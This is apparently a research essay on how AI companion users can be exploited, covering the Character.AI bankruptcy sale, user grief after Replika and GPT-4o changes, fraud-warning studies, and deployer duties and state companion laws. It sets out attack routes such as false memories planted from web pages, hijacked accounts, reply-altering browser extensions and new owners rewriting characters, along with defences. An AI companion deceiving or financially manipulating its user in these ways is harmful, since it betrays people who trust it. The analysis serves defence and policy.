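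Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made an opening bid of $10 million for Character.AI's app and its users' data. The company was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI selected it. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes the objection that 42 attorneys general filed on November 23. The plan covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The buyer would receive the chats, IP addresses, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. It would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and it could sell the data again.

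The attorneys general also objected that nobody knew who was behind the bid. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The company then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that the Justice Department's office and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder, but the states continued to oppose the plan.

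Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company told its critics that the Smirks and Pangs deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said the buyer would keep running the platform, user information would move with the platform so people could keep their characters and chat histories, and no accounts or data of users under 18 would be included.

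As of December 5, 2026, the sale still needed court approval. The court had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sale around December 31.

The winning bid is less than $3 per monthly user, and that also covers the brand and the models. Smirks and Pangs has given no sign of wanting to exploit anyone, but at that price a dishonest buyer with enough capital could probably acquire many established relationships without the weeks of work a romance scammer puts into each one.

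### What would bind a new owner

If the company's description is accurate, users will keep companions that they would have lost if the service had closed. But an owner that runs the service can do more with the conversations than a data broker could, because it also controls the characters. In an earlier bankruptcy, states opposed the sale of customers' data by the genetic testing company 23andMe (*The States’ Objection to the Debtors’ Proposed Sale of Customers’ Assets*, 2025). A buyer of genetic data learns a great deal about the customers but does not gain control of a character they talk to regularly.

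The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 offered users little protection. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and users' consent expire when the sale closes. The buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order letting the chats move without further consent and protecting the buyer from claims over past conversations. The parties signed it before the auction, so the final terms may be better. The company says the buyer is committed to its existing safety and privacy standards.

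Lawyers and analysts disagree about how much the old privacy policy would protect users. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley in October that the policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to a new one. The attorneys general concluded from the later contract that the buyer would not have to follow the old policy. The judge could settle the matter in the sale order, although the contract says the order must not impose duties that the buyer hasn't accepted. The judge may have some room to insist on such duties because there is a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings.

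Even a strict privacy order that banned selling or sharing conversations would not stop a new owner from rewriting a character to recommend the owner's products. Users would have to rely on general consumer law for protection, unless the order also covered changes to the characters.

The exclusion of minors is also incomplete, because the company can exclude only the users it knows to be under 18. The conversations of a child who gave a false age could still be transferred. Jones also argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because the company may have used data it had no right to collect. Jones acknowledges that the assets lose value over time. A long pause could also push the company towards closing the service, which would protect the archive but end users' relationships with their companions.

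### What users did when companions changed or disappeared

The best-studied change happened at Replika. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning, and companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject".

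*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Much of this increase came from people posting more. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Replika let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

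Not every update has this effect. Around the launch of Replika's "Ask Replika" feature in June 2023, the share of negative posts fell by 4 points. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the February change was worse because users felt they had lost the original companion. They draw on psychological research in which people relied more on morality and personality than on memories when judging whether someone was still the same person. If this also applies to companions, a user might notice a change in manner sooner than a false memory, which would favor attacks that leave the companion's manner unchanged.

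When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed access to the older GPT-4o, users of a general assistant reacted in a similar way, and many protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the protest, which found that people objected partly because they relied on the model for tasks and partly because they considered it an irreplaceable companion. Whether users had been given a choice also affected how they judged the change.

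Do and colleagues compared 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They measured the language of Reddit communities before and after each one, and used other communities to account for unrelated trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. Users' responses tended to be worse when the change cut off more of the relationship and when the company gave them less help with the transition. The averages probably overstate the effect of updates in general, because the researchers included most changes only if users had visibly reacted badly. They included complete closures and losses of access regardless of how users reacted.

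When the companion app Soulmate shut down, a researcher named Banks collected responses from 58 of its users. Most experienced the closure as a complex loss, often describing it as a death, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

### False offers of restoration

The Soulmate users' search for another service suggests that scammers could exploit a closure. A scammer could contact users, claim to have saved their companions and ask for payment, a login or a copy of the old chats. Those chats would give the scammer the history that an impostor usually lacks. This is an inference from how users behaved after real closures, not a known fraud.

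Genuine restorations would make a scammer's offer to restore a companion easier to believe. Replika's users waited seven weeks for theirs, and at first many did not know why their companions had changed or how long it would last. A stranger who could explain the change and promise to reverse it would have found many people willing to listen. The scammer might not need to imitate the companion well, since a user who has paid for a restoration could blame any mistakes on an imperfect copy.

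### Whether updates help an impostor

Frequent updates might also teach users to accept changes in a companion's personality. If the real companion becomes colder or more talkative every few months, a user may assume that the next odd change is another update. An impostor could then imitate the companion less accurately and still fool the user. This is also an inference, because the studies of updates measured distress and did not test whether users could spot an impostor.

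Users can notice a change in their companion without suspecting an intruder. Replika's users noticed the change at once and were still posting more negatively weeks later, so they had hardly learned to accept it. They correctly blamed the company, but someone whose companion had been hijacked could mistakenly do the same. The bank customers who typed their passwords after reading a notice about an upgrade made a similar mistake.

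*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that users feel they have lost the original companion only when an update changes several of its most distinctive features and they can't fit the differences into their existing picture of it. A new owner or a patient impostor could therefore change one feature at a time, and users might not notice. Researchers could test this by giving some users several announced updates and others none, then replacing the companion in both groups and comparing how many users became suspicious.

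### Consent, deletion, export and notice

Saubestre argues that, at a minimum, a buyer should get users' data only if they opt in. This would protect people who have lost interest in the service, since their silence would count as a refusal. It would protect attached users less if refusing meant losing the companion. People who expect to mourn a companion, as many Replika users did, would probably agree to almost any terms. It would be fairer to let them keep the companion while refusing any other use of their old conversations, such as advertising.

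Deleting data before the transfer is more reliable, because a new owner can't misuse what it never receives. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) explains that Character.AI's users can already delete their accounts and request a copy of their data. But deleting the account also ends the relationship, and many people who stopped using the app years ago may not know about the sale.

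A deployer could delete dormant accounts itself before a sale. Character.AI has more than 21 million US accounts but only 12 million monthly users worldwide. If each user has one account, at least 9 million of the US accounts go unused in a given month. Deleting accounts that had been idle for a year, after warning their owners, would remove many intimate conversations and end few active relationships. The buyer would presumably pay somewhat less, leaving less money for the company's creditors. The deployer would also have to delete the data it kept out of the sale, such as the minors' chats, because it would otherwise still hold that data.

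An export, which Do and colleagues count as a form of transition support, lets users keep their history and perhaps rebuild the companion elsewhere. However, a companion rebuilt on another model may seem like a different one. The exported file is also valuable to thieves, who can persuade a user to upload it to a fake restoration service. The deployer could reduce that risk by checking which services can accept the file safely and telling users their names.

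Advance notice gives users time to choose among these options. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were more attached. Researchers who studied the closure of Moxie, a social robot for children, recommended that companies communicate clearly and help families say goodbye. Knox and colleagues suggest giving a companion a happier ending. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, left with a partner instead of dying.

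The notice has to be understandable and early enough to act on. Character.AI published its sale notice on its blog on November 5, mostly in legal language, and set November 18 as the deadline for general objections. It filed the 60-page contract with Smirks and Pangs only two days before that deadline. A short in-app message with the buyer's name, the transfer date and buttons to export or delete conversations would have served ordinary users better. If a service is closing, the company should also say in the message whether it will ever restore the companions. If it won't, users would know to distrust anyone who later offers to bring one back in the company's name.

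## Safeguards that work when the user trusts the attacker

The usual advice for avoiding fraud is to be wary of strangers and to talk to someone you trust before sending money. If an attacker controls a user's AI companion, the user could follow this advice by asking the companion. Safeguards therefore have to work even if the user never becomes suspicious. They can limit what the companion asks for, delay the payment, bring in another person, or detect the attack from the conversation.

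### How well warnings work

Warnings are most likely to work at the moment of payment. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several kinds in a simulated banking app. The 8,958 UK adults who completed the experiment each used one of eight versions of the app. They decided whether to make each of three payments, one of them fraudulent, and had an incentive to make only the genuine ones. The ordinary version already contained warnings like those British banks use.

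| Version of the app | People who paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 57% |
| Prominent buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Buttons, and warnings mainly on risky payments | 4% | 50% |

Adding messages about how much the user could lose reduced the share who paid the fraudster by only 18%, to about 18% of participants. The messages had no significant effect on people who encountered the fraud in their third payment, probably because they had stopped paying attention, though the buttons still worked. Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who have doubts need an easy way out more than they need more information.

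The scams in this trial involved a kitchen invoice, a second-hand laptop and a tax bill, so it didn't test payments to someone the participant loved. The buttons also discouraged genuine payments. The researchers think the trial exaggerated this effect, since participants knew some requests might be fake. But a third of the payments in the trial were fraudulent, whereas a real bank handles far more genuine payments for each fraud it could stop.

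Warnings sent in advance have a weaker record. In September 2020, a Danish bank messaged its customers over 40 about criminals who phone people and pose as the police, the tax office or the bank itself. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers and found no significant effect from the message. Of the 247 cases, 149 involved fraudulent phone calls, which the message had warned about. One of the bank's fraud experts thought it odd for a bank to tell people not to trust callers from the bank. A companion that warned its user about hijacked companions would likewise be telling the user not to trust messages that seem to come from it.

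More personal warnings work better. Jensen and colleagues describe a trial in which volunteers phoned 895 past fraud victims, then called back two or four weeks later with a mock scam. People who had heard a warning were less likely to fall for it, even if the warning had been about a different scam. In another trial, a short video or text made people less interested in fraudulent investments, and the effect lasted at least six months with one reminder.

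*A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) measured real payments. US postal inspectors wrote to randomly chosen older people who had already sent money to mail scammers, then checked intercepted mail for new payments from them. Over four months, one letter reduced the rate of repeat victimization by 8.6%. A letter followed by five more mailings reduced it by 22.4%, so more than three-quarters of the expected repeat victims still paid again.

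Letters look far more effective in studies without a control group. Western Australia's Project Sunbird sends letters to people who have been sending money to certain West African countries. WA ScamNet's *Scam Review 15* reports that 72% of recipients stopped in 2014–15, but some of them would have stopped anyway. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre adds that the project tracked transfers to only five countries for three months, at a time when scammers were increasingly asking for payment through Australian accounts. Customers of the Australian bank NAB abandoned more than $100 million in payments in the 15 months after it introduced alerts (NAB, 2024). The same caution applies to that figure, and some of the payments may have been genuine.

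Improving people's well-being may protect them from scams better than educating them does. *Simulating Well-Being and Literacy Interventions to Reduce Elder Scam Susceptibility* (DeLiema and Sur, 2022) used seven years of data on older adults to simulate different interventions, and found that improving well-being reduced susceptibility more than improving financial and health literacy did. If this is right, a companion that makes a lonely user happier might also make them harder for strangers to scam, while leaving them exposed to whoever controls the companion.

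### Why victims dismiss warnings

*Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms. In 42% of them, the victim misled the firm about the payment, often under the scammer's influence. One supplied fabricated documents. The review covered only frauds that had succeeded, so it can't show how often questioning works. But it does show that a warning may fail because the customer has to believe the bank over someone they love, and that person may already have told them what to say.

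Two of the people Whitty and Buchanan (2015) interviewed for *The Online dating romance scam* knew their partner was fake and said they would still pay to continue the relationship. Another interviewee had cut off a close friend for calling the relationship a scam. When the friend turned out to be right, the interviewee was too ashamed to tell her.

An automated warning may have little effect on a scam that develops in stages. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) compared people who received a single AI warning during a simulated scam with people who received none. The warned group was slightly more suspicious on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.339). With only 60 participants, the test was too small to rule out a useful effect.

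A user who receives a warning from their bank can ask their AI companion about it. An attacker who has hijacked the companion can then reply, in a voice the user has trusted for years, that banks say this to everyone. Nobody has documented this with a companion, so this is an inference from how romance scammers coach their victims.

### Limits on what the assistant can ask for

A deployer can forbid its assistant from asking for money, passwords or login codes, and from inviting the user to another app. It should enforce the rule with software outside the model, because an attacker who can alter the model's instructions or memory may be able to override a rule that exists only there. The software would check every reply and hold back payment links, account numbers, cryptocurrency addresses and invitations to outside messaging services. A false memory might still lead the assistant to ask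 for a fee the user doesn't owe, but the software would block the request before the user saw it.

A recommendation that comes without any request, like the investment tip in the invented example, is difficult to stop. The deployer would have to prevent the companion from recommending any particular investment, lender or adviser, while still letting it explain what an index fund is. A companion's users would lose little from this restriction, but users of a general assistant would lose more, because many of them want help comparing real products.

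A general assistant could instead answer such questions in a separate conversation, without its usual persona or saved memories. A planted memory could not affect the answer, and the advice would not come in the companion's affectionate manner. But the user would have to explain their circumstances again for the advice to take them into account. No study has tested this arrangement.

Limits on requests work only where the deployer controls what the user sees, as does any monitoring the deployer carries out.

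| Attack | Limit on requests | Monitoring by the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| False memory | Blocks direct requests; a subtle recommendation may get through | Can help |
| Thief logged in to the account | Blocks requests made through the companion, but not messages sent elsewhere | Can help |
| Character written by a stranger | Works if the platform applies it to every character | Can help |
| Lookalike app | No effect | The deployer sees nothing |
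| Browser extension that alters replies | No effect, because the change comes after the check | The deployer sees only the original replies |
| Phone call in a cloned voice | No effect | The deployer sees nothing |
| Dishonest new owner | The owner can remove it | The owner controls it |

A rule that the companion never asks for money protects users from an impostor outside the app only if they know the rule. The deployer can easily undermine it by having the companion sell upgrades or virtual gifts, which teaches users that the companion does ask for money. The deployer should therefore keep its own sales on a separate payment page.

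### Payment holds

A bank can delay a payment without knowing whether a thief, a false memory or a cloned voice prompted it. A hold is therefore useful against every attack in the table, as long as the money passes through an institution that notices something wrong.

FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, lets them hold payments for up to 55 business days if they suspect someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older or has an impairment that prevents them from protecting themselves. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed a shorter "speed bump" of up to five business days for customers of any age. The version that FINRA (2026) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in August allows up to ten.

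The delay gives the firm time to talk to the customer away from the scammer's influence. Ashraf proposes a similar protocol, "Calm, Check, Confirm", in which people pause and check a request independently before acting, but it has not yet been tested. With a hijacked companion, a pause may achieve little alone. The user will probably talk to the companion every evening of the ten days, so what the firm says during that time matters more than the length of the wait.

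The cases in the FCA review show how much depends on the staff. One employee sent a customer case studies of romance scams, and when the employee phoned again later, the customer had grown suspicious too. At another firm, a customer who wanted to send cryptocurrency to a "partner" in the military in Iraq showed staff screenshots of the conversations. Staff approved the payment, and they missed the fraud on four occasions. A firm that relied on standard chat scripts did badly in nearly all of its cases.

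Banks also miss payments that look ordinary. One victim lost more than £72,000 in 403 payments over a year, and the bank did not notice the pattern. Romance scammers' small first requests make the bank's software more likely to treat the recipient as safe. A hijacker would be suited by a single large payment, which should be easier to spot.

FINRA acknowledges that holds can make customers miss investments or important payments, and that some people will resent the interference, but it could not estimate these effects. The benefits are also uncertain. DeLiema and Kolluri (2025) note in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* that there is little research on what protects older people from fraud. DeLiema has been studying whether account holds protect them.

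### Trusted contacts

A trusted contact is someone a customer names in advance, whom the firm may call if it suspects a problem. The contact has no power over the account. In a survey cited by FINRA, 42% of US investors said they had named one. Of those who had not, 81% did not recall being asked and 49% were willing to name one. If all the willing investors did so, about two-thirds of investors would have a trusted contact.

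The FCA found several cases in which relatives reported a fraud but the bank was reluctant to act because the customer had not authorized them. Naming the person beforehand solves this problem and gives the firm someone to talk to who is not under the scammer's influence.

OpenAI offers a similar feature to protect users at risk of self-harm. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that an adult user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the company's software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they judge the risk to be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason but no details of the chat.

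The feature does not cover fraud and would need some changes to do so. The user can remove the contact in the settings at any time, so a thief who was logged in presumably could too. ChatGPT also gives its notice inside the conversation, where a thief might see it first. A version for fraud could delay a contact's removal by a few days and tell the contact about it.

Some attached users have nobody to name as a trusted contact. Others might name a controlling partner, who could be the person tampering with the AI companion. FINRA's rules let a firm skip notifying a contact it suspects of involvement in the exploitation, and a deployer would need a similar exception.

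### Detecting suspicious conversations

The content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested recognized no romance-baiting scams, but even a much better detector would have trouble with how rare the attacks are. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a service has one million users and that attackers target 100 of them in a month. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

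True alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of alerts that are correct: 90 / 10,089 ≈ 0.9%

About one alert in 112 would be real. At ten minutes each, reviewing the month's alerts would take nearly 1,700 hours. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would make about one alert in 12 real. The deployer could also run a second detector on the flagged conversations. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 81 real alerts and about 100 false ones would remain. In practice, the two would probably make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a user who really has met someone new and is thinking about investing.

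The number of false alarms a deployer can accept depends on what follows an alert. Locking 10,000 people out of their companions to protect 90 would be cruel. Blocking outside links in their chats for a day, or asking them on a separate screen whether they recently changed the companion's settings, would be a minor nuisance. Neither measure would require an employee to read anything.

Some useful signals have little to do with what the user confides. The software could check whether the companion first mentions a particular investment after a login from a new device, an edit to the persona, or the addition of a memory that came from a web page. In one of the FCA's cases, a new-device alert that looked like an account takeover led the bank to discover a romance fraud. Combining these signals should produce fewer false alarms than using any one alone, though nobody has published error rates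 for companion apps.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

In the illustration, employees who read every flagged chat would see the private conversations of about 111 unaffected users for each real victim. People tell companions things they tell nobody else, and some would stop if they knew staff might be reading. Others might move to an app with no monitoring, where an attack would be harder to detect.

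A deployer can reduce this loss of privacy by having software do the first check, on the user's device where possible, and by showing reviewers only the companion's messages. These would include any request for money, but they also repeat some of what the user said. OpenAI withholds transcripts from the trusted contact, but this doesn't protect the user's privacy from OpenAI's own reviewers.

The alerts are sensitive too. A list of users who seem lonely, have savings and tend to follow their companion's advice would be more useful to a scammer than most of the chats. The original plan for Character.AI's sale would have given the buyer the risk scores of users the company had flagged. A deployer that monitors for scams should delete each alert soon after resolving it.

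### Recovery from a double loss

Victims of romance scams suffer what Whitty and Buchanan call a "double hit", because they lose both their money and the relationship. Their findings come from 20 interviews, evidently the same ones behind Whitty's model of the scam's stages. Most interviewees found losing the relationship more upsetting than losing the money, and many compared the end of the relationship to a death. How badly they were affected did not depend on how much money they had lost, and those who had lost none also felt victimized. A few had considered suicide.

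Most victims struggled to separate the criminal from the person they had loved, even after the police explained who had been writing to them. One woman's children helped by telling her to picture the criminal whenever she thought of her partner. Someone whose companion was hijacked may find this separation easier, because the companion existed before the attack and the deployer may be able to restore it. But they may wonder which of the companion's kind words came from the attacker. No research has followed such users.

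A deployer that discovers an attack should tell the user when it began, which messages it affected and what the attacker could read. Anyone who has sent money or shared a password needs to know at once, so they can call their bank on a number they already have. The notice should also go to users who sent no money, given how the interviewees without losses felt. It should explain how the deception worked, because most of the victims blamed themselves and their families often blamed them too.

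The company, rather than the companion, should tell the user that someone posed as the companion. After some of the victims interviewed discovered the fraud, the scammers returned with new stories. One posed as a police officer who could recover the money for a fee. Another confessed to the scam but claimed to have truly fallen in love, and the victim planned to send more money. A companion that said "that wasn't me, but I still love you" would sound much like the second scammer. The company's notice should appear on a separate screen in the app and warn that anyone who charges to recover the money or the companion is a fraud.

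Many users will need to talk to a person. Some interviewees had tried counseling, but the counselors had never heard of the crime and said they could offer little help. Police officers who were sympathetic when they contacted victims did help, although a few victims then fell in love with the officer. Support staff should expect this and make their role clear. One firm in the FCA review called a victim 11 times in six weeks.

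The user may want to talk to the companion again that evening. Taking it away would add to what the user has already lost, so the deployer should restore a version from before the attack, if it has one, and keep the limits on requests in place. If the deployer can't tell from its records exactly when the attack began, it should tell the user so. A user who is promised a clean copy and then finds another false memory will have little reason to believe the next notice.

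## What deployers owe emotionally attached users

Most safeguards against a hijacked companion cost the deployer money or make its product less convenient, so many deployers will probably not adopt them unless they have to. Companies already have a general duty to take reasonable care of their customers' data. It is less clear whether they owe more to attached users, or who should pay when an outsider exploits that attachment.

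### The case for a special duty

The argument for a special duty has four premises:

1. The deployer invites its users' attachment or profits from it.
2. Attachment foreseeably makes those users easier for a third party to exploit.
3. The deployer can prevent much of this harm at a lower cost than the users or anyone else.
4. A company that profits from a foreseeable danger to its customers, and can reduce it most cheaply, should take reasonable steps to do so.

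If all four are true, a deployer owes attached users more protection from third parties than a company owes people who only store files with it.

Companion apps invite attachment by selling companionship, and some use guilt to stop users from leaving. In a letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), 44 attorneys general told AI companies that benefiting from children's engagement gives them a legal obligation to children. The letter was about harm from the chatbots themselves, such as sexualized chats, but the same reasoning applies to harm from third parties.

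The premise is harder to apply to general assistants. Freire and colleagues distinguish human-like design, such as a name, a voice or emotional language, from the user's tendency to see a mind in the machine. A deployer chooses the design but can't fully control how users respond to it. OpenAI did not sell GPT-4o as a companion, but some users mourned it. A deployer learns about such attachments from complaints and its own data, and then knowingly earns money from attached users. Its duty would then rest on what it knows, even if it never invited the attachment.

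The premise about exploitation has the weakest evidence, because no one has tested whether months of attachment make people more likely to obey a harmful request. But negligence law requires only that harm was reasonably foreseeable, and the password experiment with Indiana students showed how much a familiar name can help an attacker. If attachment turned out to make users no easier to exploit than ordinary trust does, deployers would still have a duty to protect them, but it would be the same duty they owe everyone who trusts the assistant.

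Attachment can also matter under ordinary negligence law. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a precaution is reasonable if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose third parties get a fake investment tip to 100 users of an assistant, and everyone who follows it loses $20,000. If 5% of ordinary users and 15% of attached users would follow it, the expected losses are:

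Ordinary users: 100 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $100,000

Attached users: 100 × 0.15 × $20,000 = $300,000

A safeguard that cost $200,000 and stopped every attack would be worth requiring only for the attached group. The percentages are invented, and courts rarely calculate this explicitly, but the example shows how attachment could raise the standard of care without a new law.

Who can most easily prevent the harm depends on the route. For false memories it is the deployer, because a few paragraphs of instructions stopped most models from saving them, and users can't add those instructions themselves. The attorneys general made a similar point about children, calling the companies the "most immediate line of defense" because they can see how users interact with their products. But an app store is better placed to remove a lookalike app, and a bank to delay a payment. This supports a strong duty for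 the deployer to protect its own accounts, memories, characters and messages, and a weaker duty outside its own service, such as reporting fakes and contacting users through only one channel.

### Three models for the duty

Data-security law already gives every customer some protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, against tampering with personal data as well as leaks. In the United States, the FTC can act against a practice that causes substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

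The FTC used this power in 2023 against Ring, Amazon's home camera company. It accused Ring of failing to protect customers from intruders who tried stolen passwords, some of whom then used the cameras' speakers to threaten and insult people in their homes. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Ordinary security duties can therefore apply when an intruder speaks through a device the family trusts. They fit a planted memory less naturally, because the attacker may not have broken into anything if the assistant read a page and saved a note as its developers had designed it to do.

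Legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone who must act in the interests of a person who depends on them, as a doctor or lawyer must. Balkin argues that online companies resemble these professionals because they invite trust, collect sensitive information and are hard for users to monitor. The companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, and anyone who received the data would take on the same duties. Extending the duties to recipients would matter in a sale like Character.AI's, where state attorneys general objected that the buyer would not be bound by the old privacy policy.

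Lina Khan and David Pozen, also legal scholars, object that a company can't be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders who profit from the users' data. This conflict is a serious problem if the company itself manipulates its users. It matters much less when outsiders exploit them, because the deployer rarely profits from that. A duty to protect users from outsiders may cost shareholders money, as any other safety measure does.

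A professional's duty of loyalty would be stricter than Balkin's. A therapist must put the patient's interests first and avoid relationships that could compromise their judgment. A companion under the same duty could not plead with a user to stay, or sell virtual gifts to one who was upset. But a therapist also has training, a license and a defined purpose, whereas a companion's role can change from day to day. Lawmakers are also trying to keep companions distinct from professionals. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) notes that several states restrict chatbots from claiming to be mental health professionals, and that Colorado's restrictions also cover professions such as law and dietetics.

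The duties of care and confidentiality are enough to justify nearly all the safeguards against outsiders. A duty of loyalty is needed mainly for the deployer's own conduct, or that of a new owner who rewrites the companion to sell something.

### Objections to a special duty

Some people will find such a duty paternalistic. An adult may knowingly prefer a companion's financial advice to a bank's, and a deployer that blocks the advice replaces their judgment with its own. This is a good objection to a total ban on recommendations, but not to labeling the origin of memories or tying a login session to one device. Those measures protect the user's choice, because they keep a stranger from rewriting the companion without the user's consent.

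Another objection is that deployers would use the duty to justify reading everyone's conversations. This could happen if the law required them to detect scams and punished them for every one they missed. The law could instead require protections that don't involve reading chats, such as origin labels, short retention and a fresh login before someone exports the archive. A deployer that encrypts chats so it cannot read them should not be liable for failing to monitor them. The law would have to say this explicitly, or deployers would have a reason to avoid encryption.

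A criminal who takes a user's money should repay it if caught. The criminal's guilt doesn't by itself excuse the deployer, though, because two parties can be responsible for the same loss. A hotel that gives a guest's room key to a stranger can't excuse itself by pointing out that the stranger was the thief. But a deployer that took every reasonable precaution has done nothing comparable, so making it pay would need a different justification, such as its ability to spread the loss across many customers.

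The strongest objection may be that a costly duty would deprive people of something they value. Brigham and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, in which 25.4% of posts reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm. People whose relationships went badly may never have joined the community or may have left, so these figures don't show the balance of benefit and harm for all users. Brigham and colleagues also cite a trial of 981 people in which heavier use was associated with more loneliness and dependence.

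The benefits of attachment still matter when deployers choose safeguards. A deployer worried about lawsuits could make its companions cold and forgetful, which would harm many users who would never have been attacked. The benefits also support the deployer's duty to protect users, because someone who values the relationship has more to lose if a third party corrupts it.

### Protecting everyone or only attached users

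A deployer that gives extra protection only to users it identifies as attached could miss many who need it. Suppose that 10% of a service's million users are attached, and that a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly labels 10% of the others as attached. It would identify 80,000 attached users, miss 20,000 and mislabel 90,000, so more than half of the users it labeled as attached would not be. The resulting list would also be valuable to a scammer, as would a file of old scam alerts.

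Recent laws on children offer a different approach. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a California law signed in September 2026 makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A company can therefore avoid investigating its users by protecting them all. The same choice would make sense for attachment, and most deployers should give every user the safeguards that people barely notice, such as labels on memories.

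Deployers should base more intrusive measures on events, such as a login from a new device, not on whether the user seems lonely. They can also leave some questions about vulnerability until after a loss, when they are deciding whether to compensate the user. They would then need to examine only the people who ask for help.

### Companion laws in the United States

State laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with self-harm and with telling users that the chatbot is an AI. Tobey and colleagues count twelve such laws and identify four common themes, none of which is protection from outside attackers: disclosure, protection of minors, crisis response and limits on posing as a professional. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

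The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is typical. An operator must tell users that the companion is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't require operators to secure accounts, memories or conversations, although it leaves duties under other laws in place.

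California's chatbot law may not cover every assistant. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that companies may be unsure how the law applies to general-purpose products.

New York's first companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), is narrower. It applies to systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue, but not to those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Operators must respond to signs of self-harm and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but the law imposes no security duty and gives users no specific right to sue.

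Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) says the Oregon and Washington laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, Washington's law restricts companions from asking minors for gifts or purchases presented as necessary to maintain the relationship. This might accidentally stop a hijacker from making a companion beg for money to avoid deletion, since that request relies on the same appeal. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that Washington treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices, so a court may award actual damages and possibly triple them.

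New York's second law, also due to take effect on January 1, goes further. Associated Press' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported its enactment in October. The bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, including general assistants. An operator may not provide "unsafe" features to any user unless it has confirmed by an approved method that the user is an adult. These features include emotional appeals and encouragement to keep conversations secret, both of which would help a scammer.

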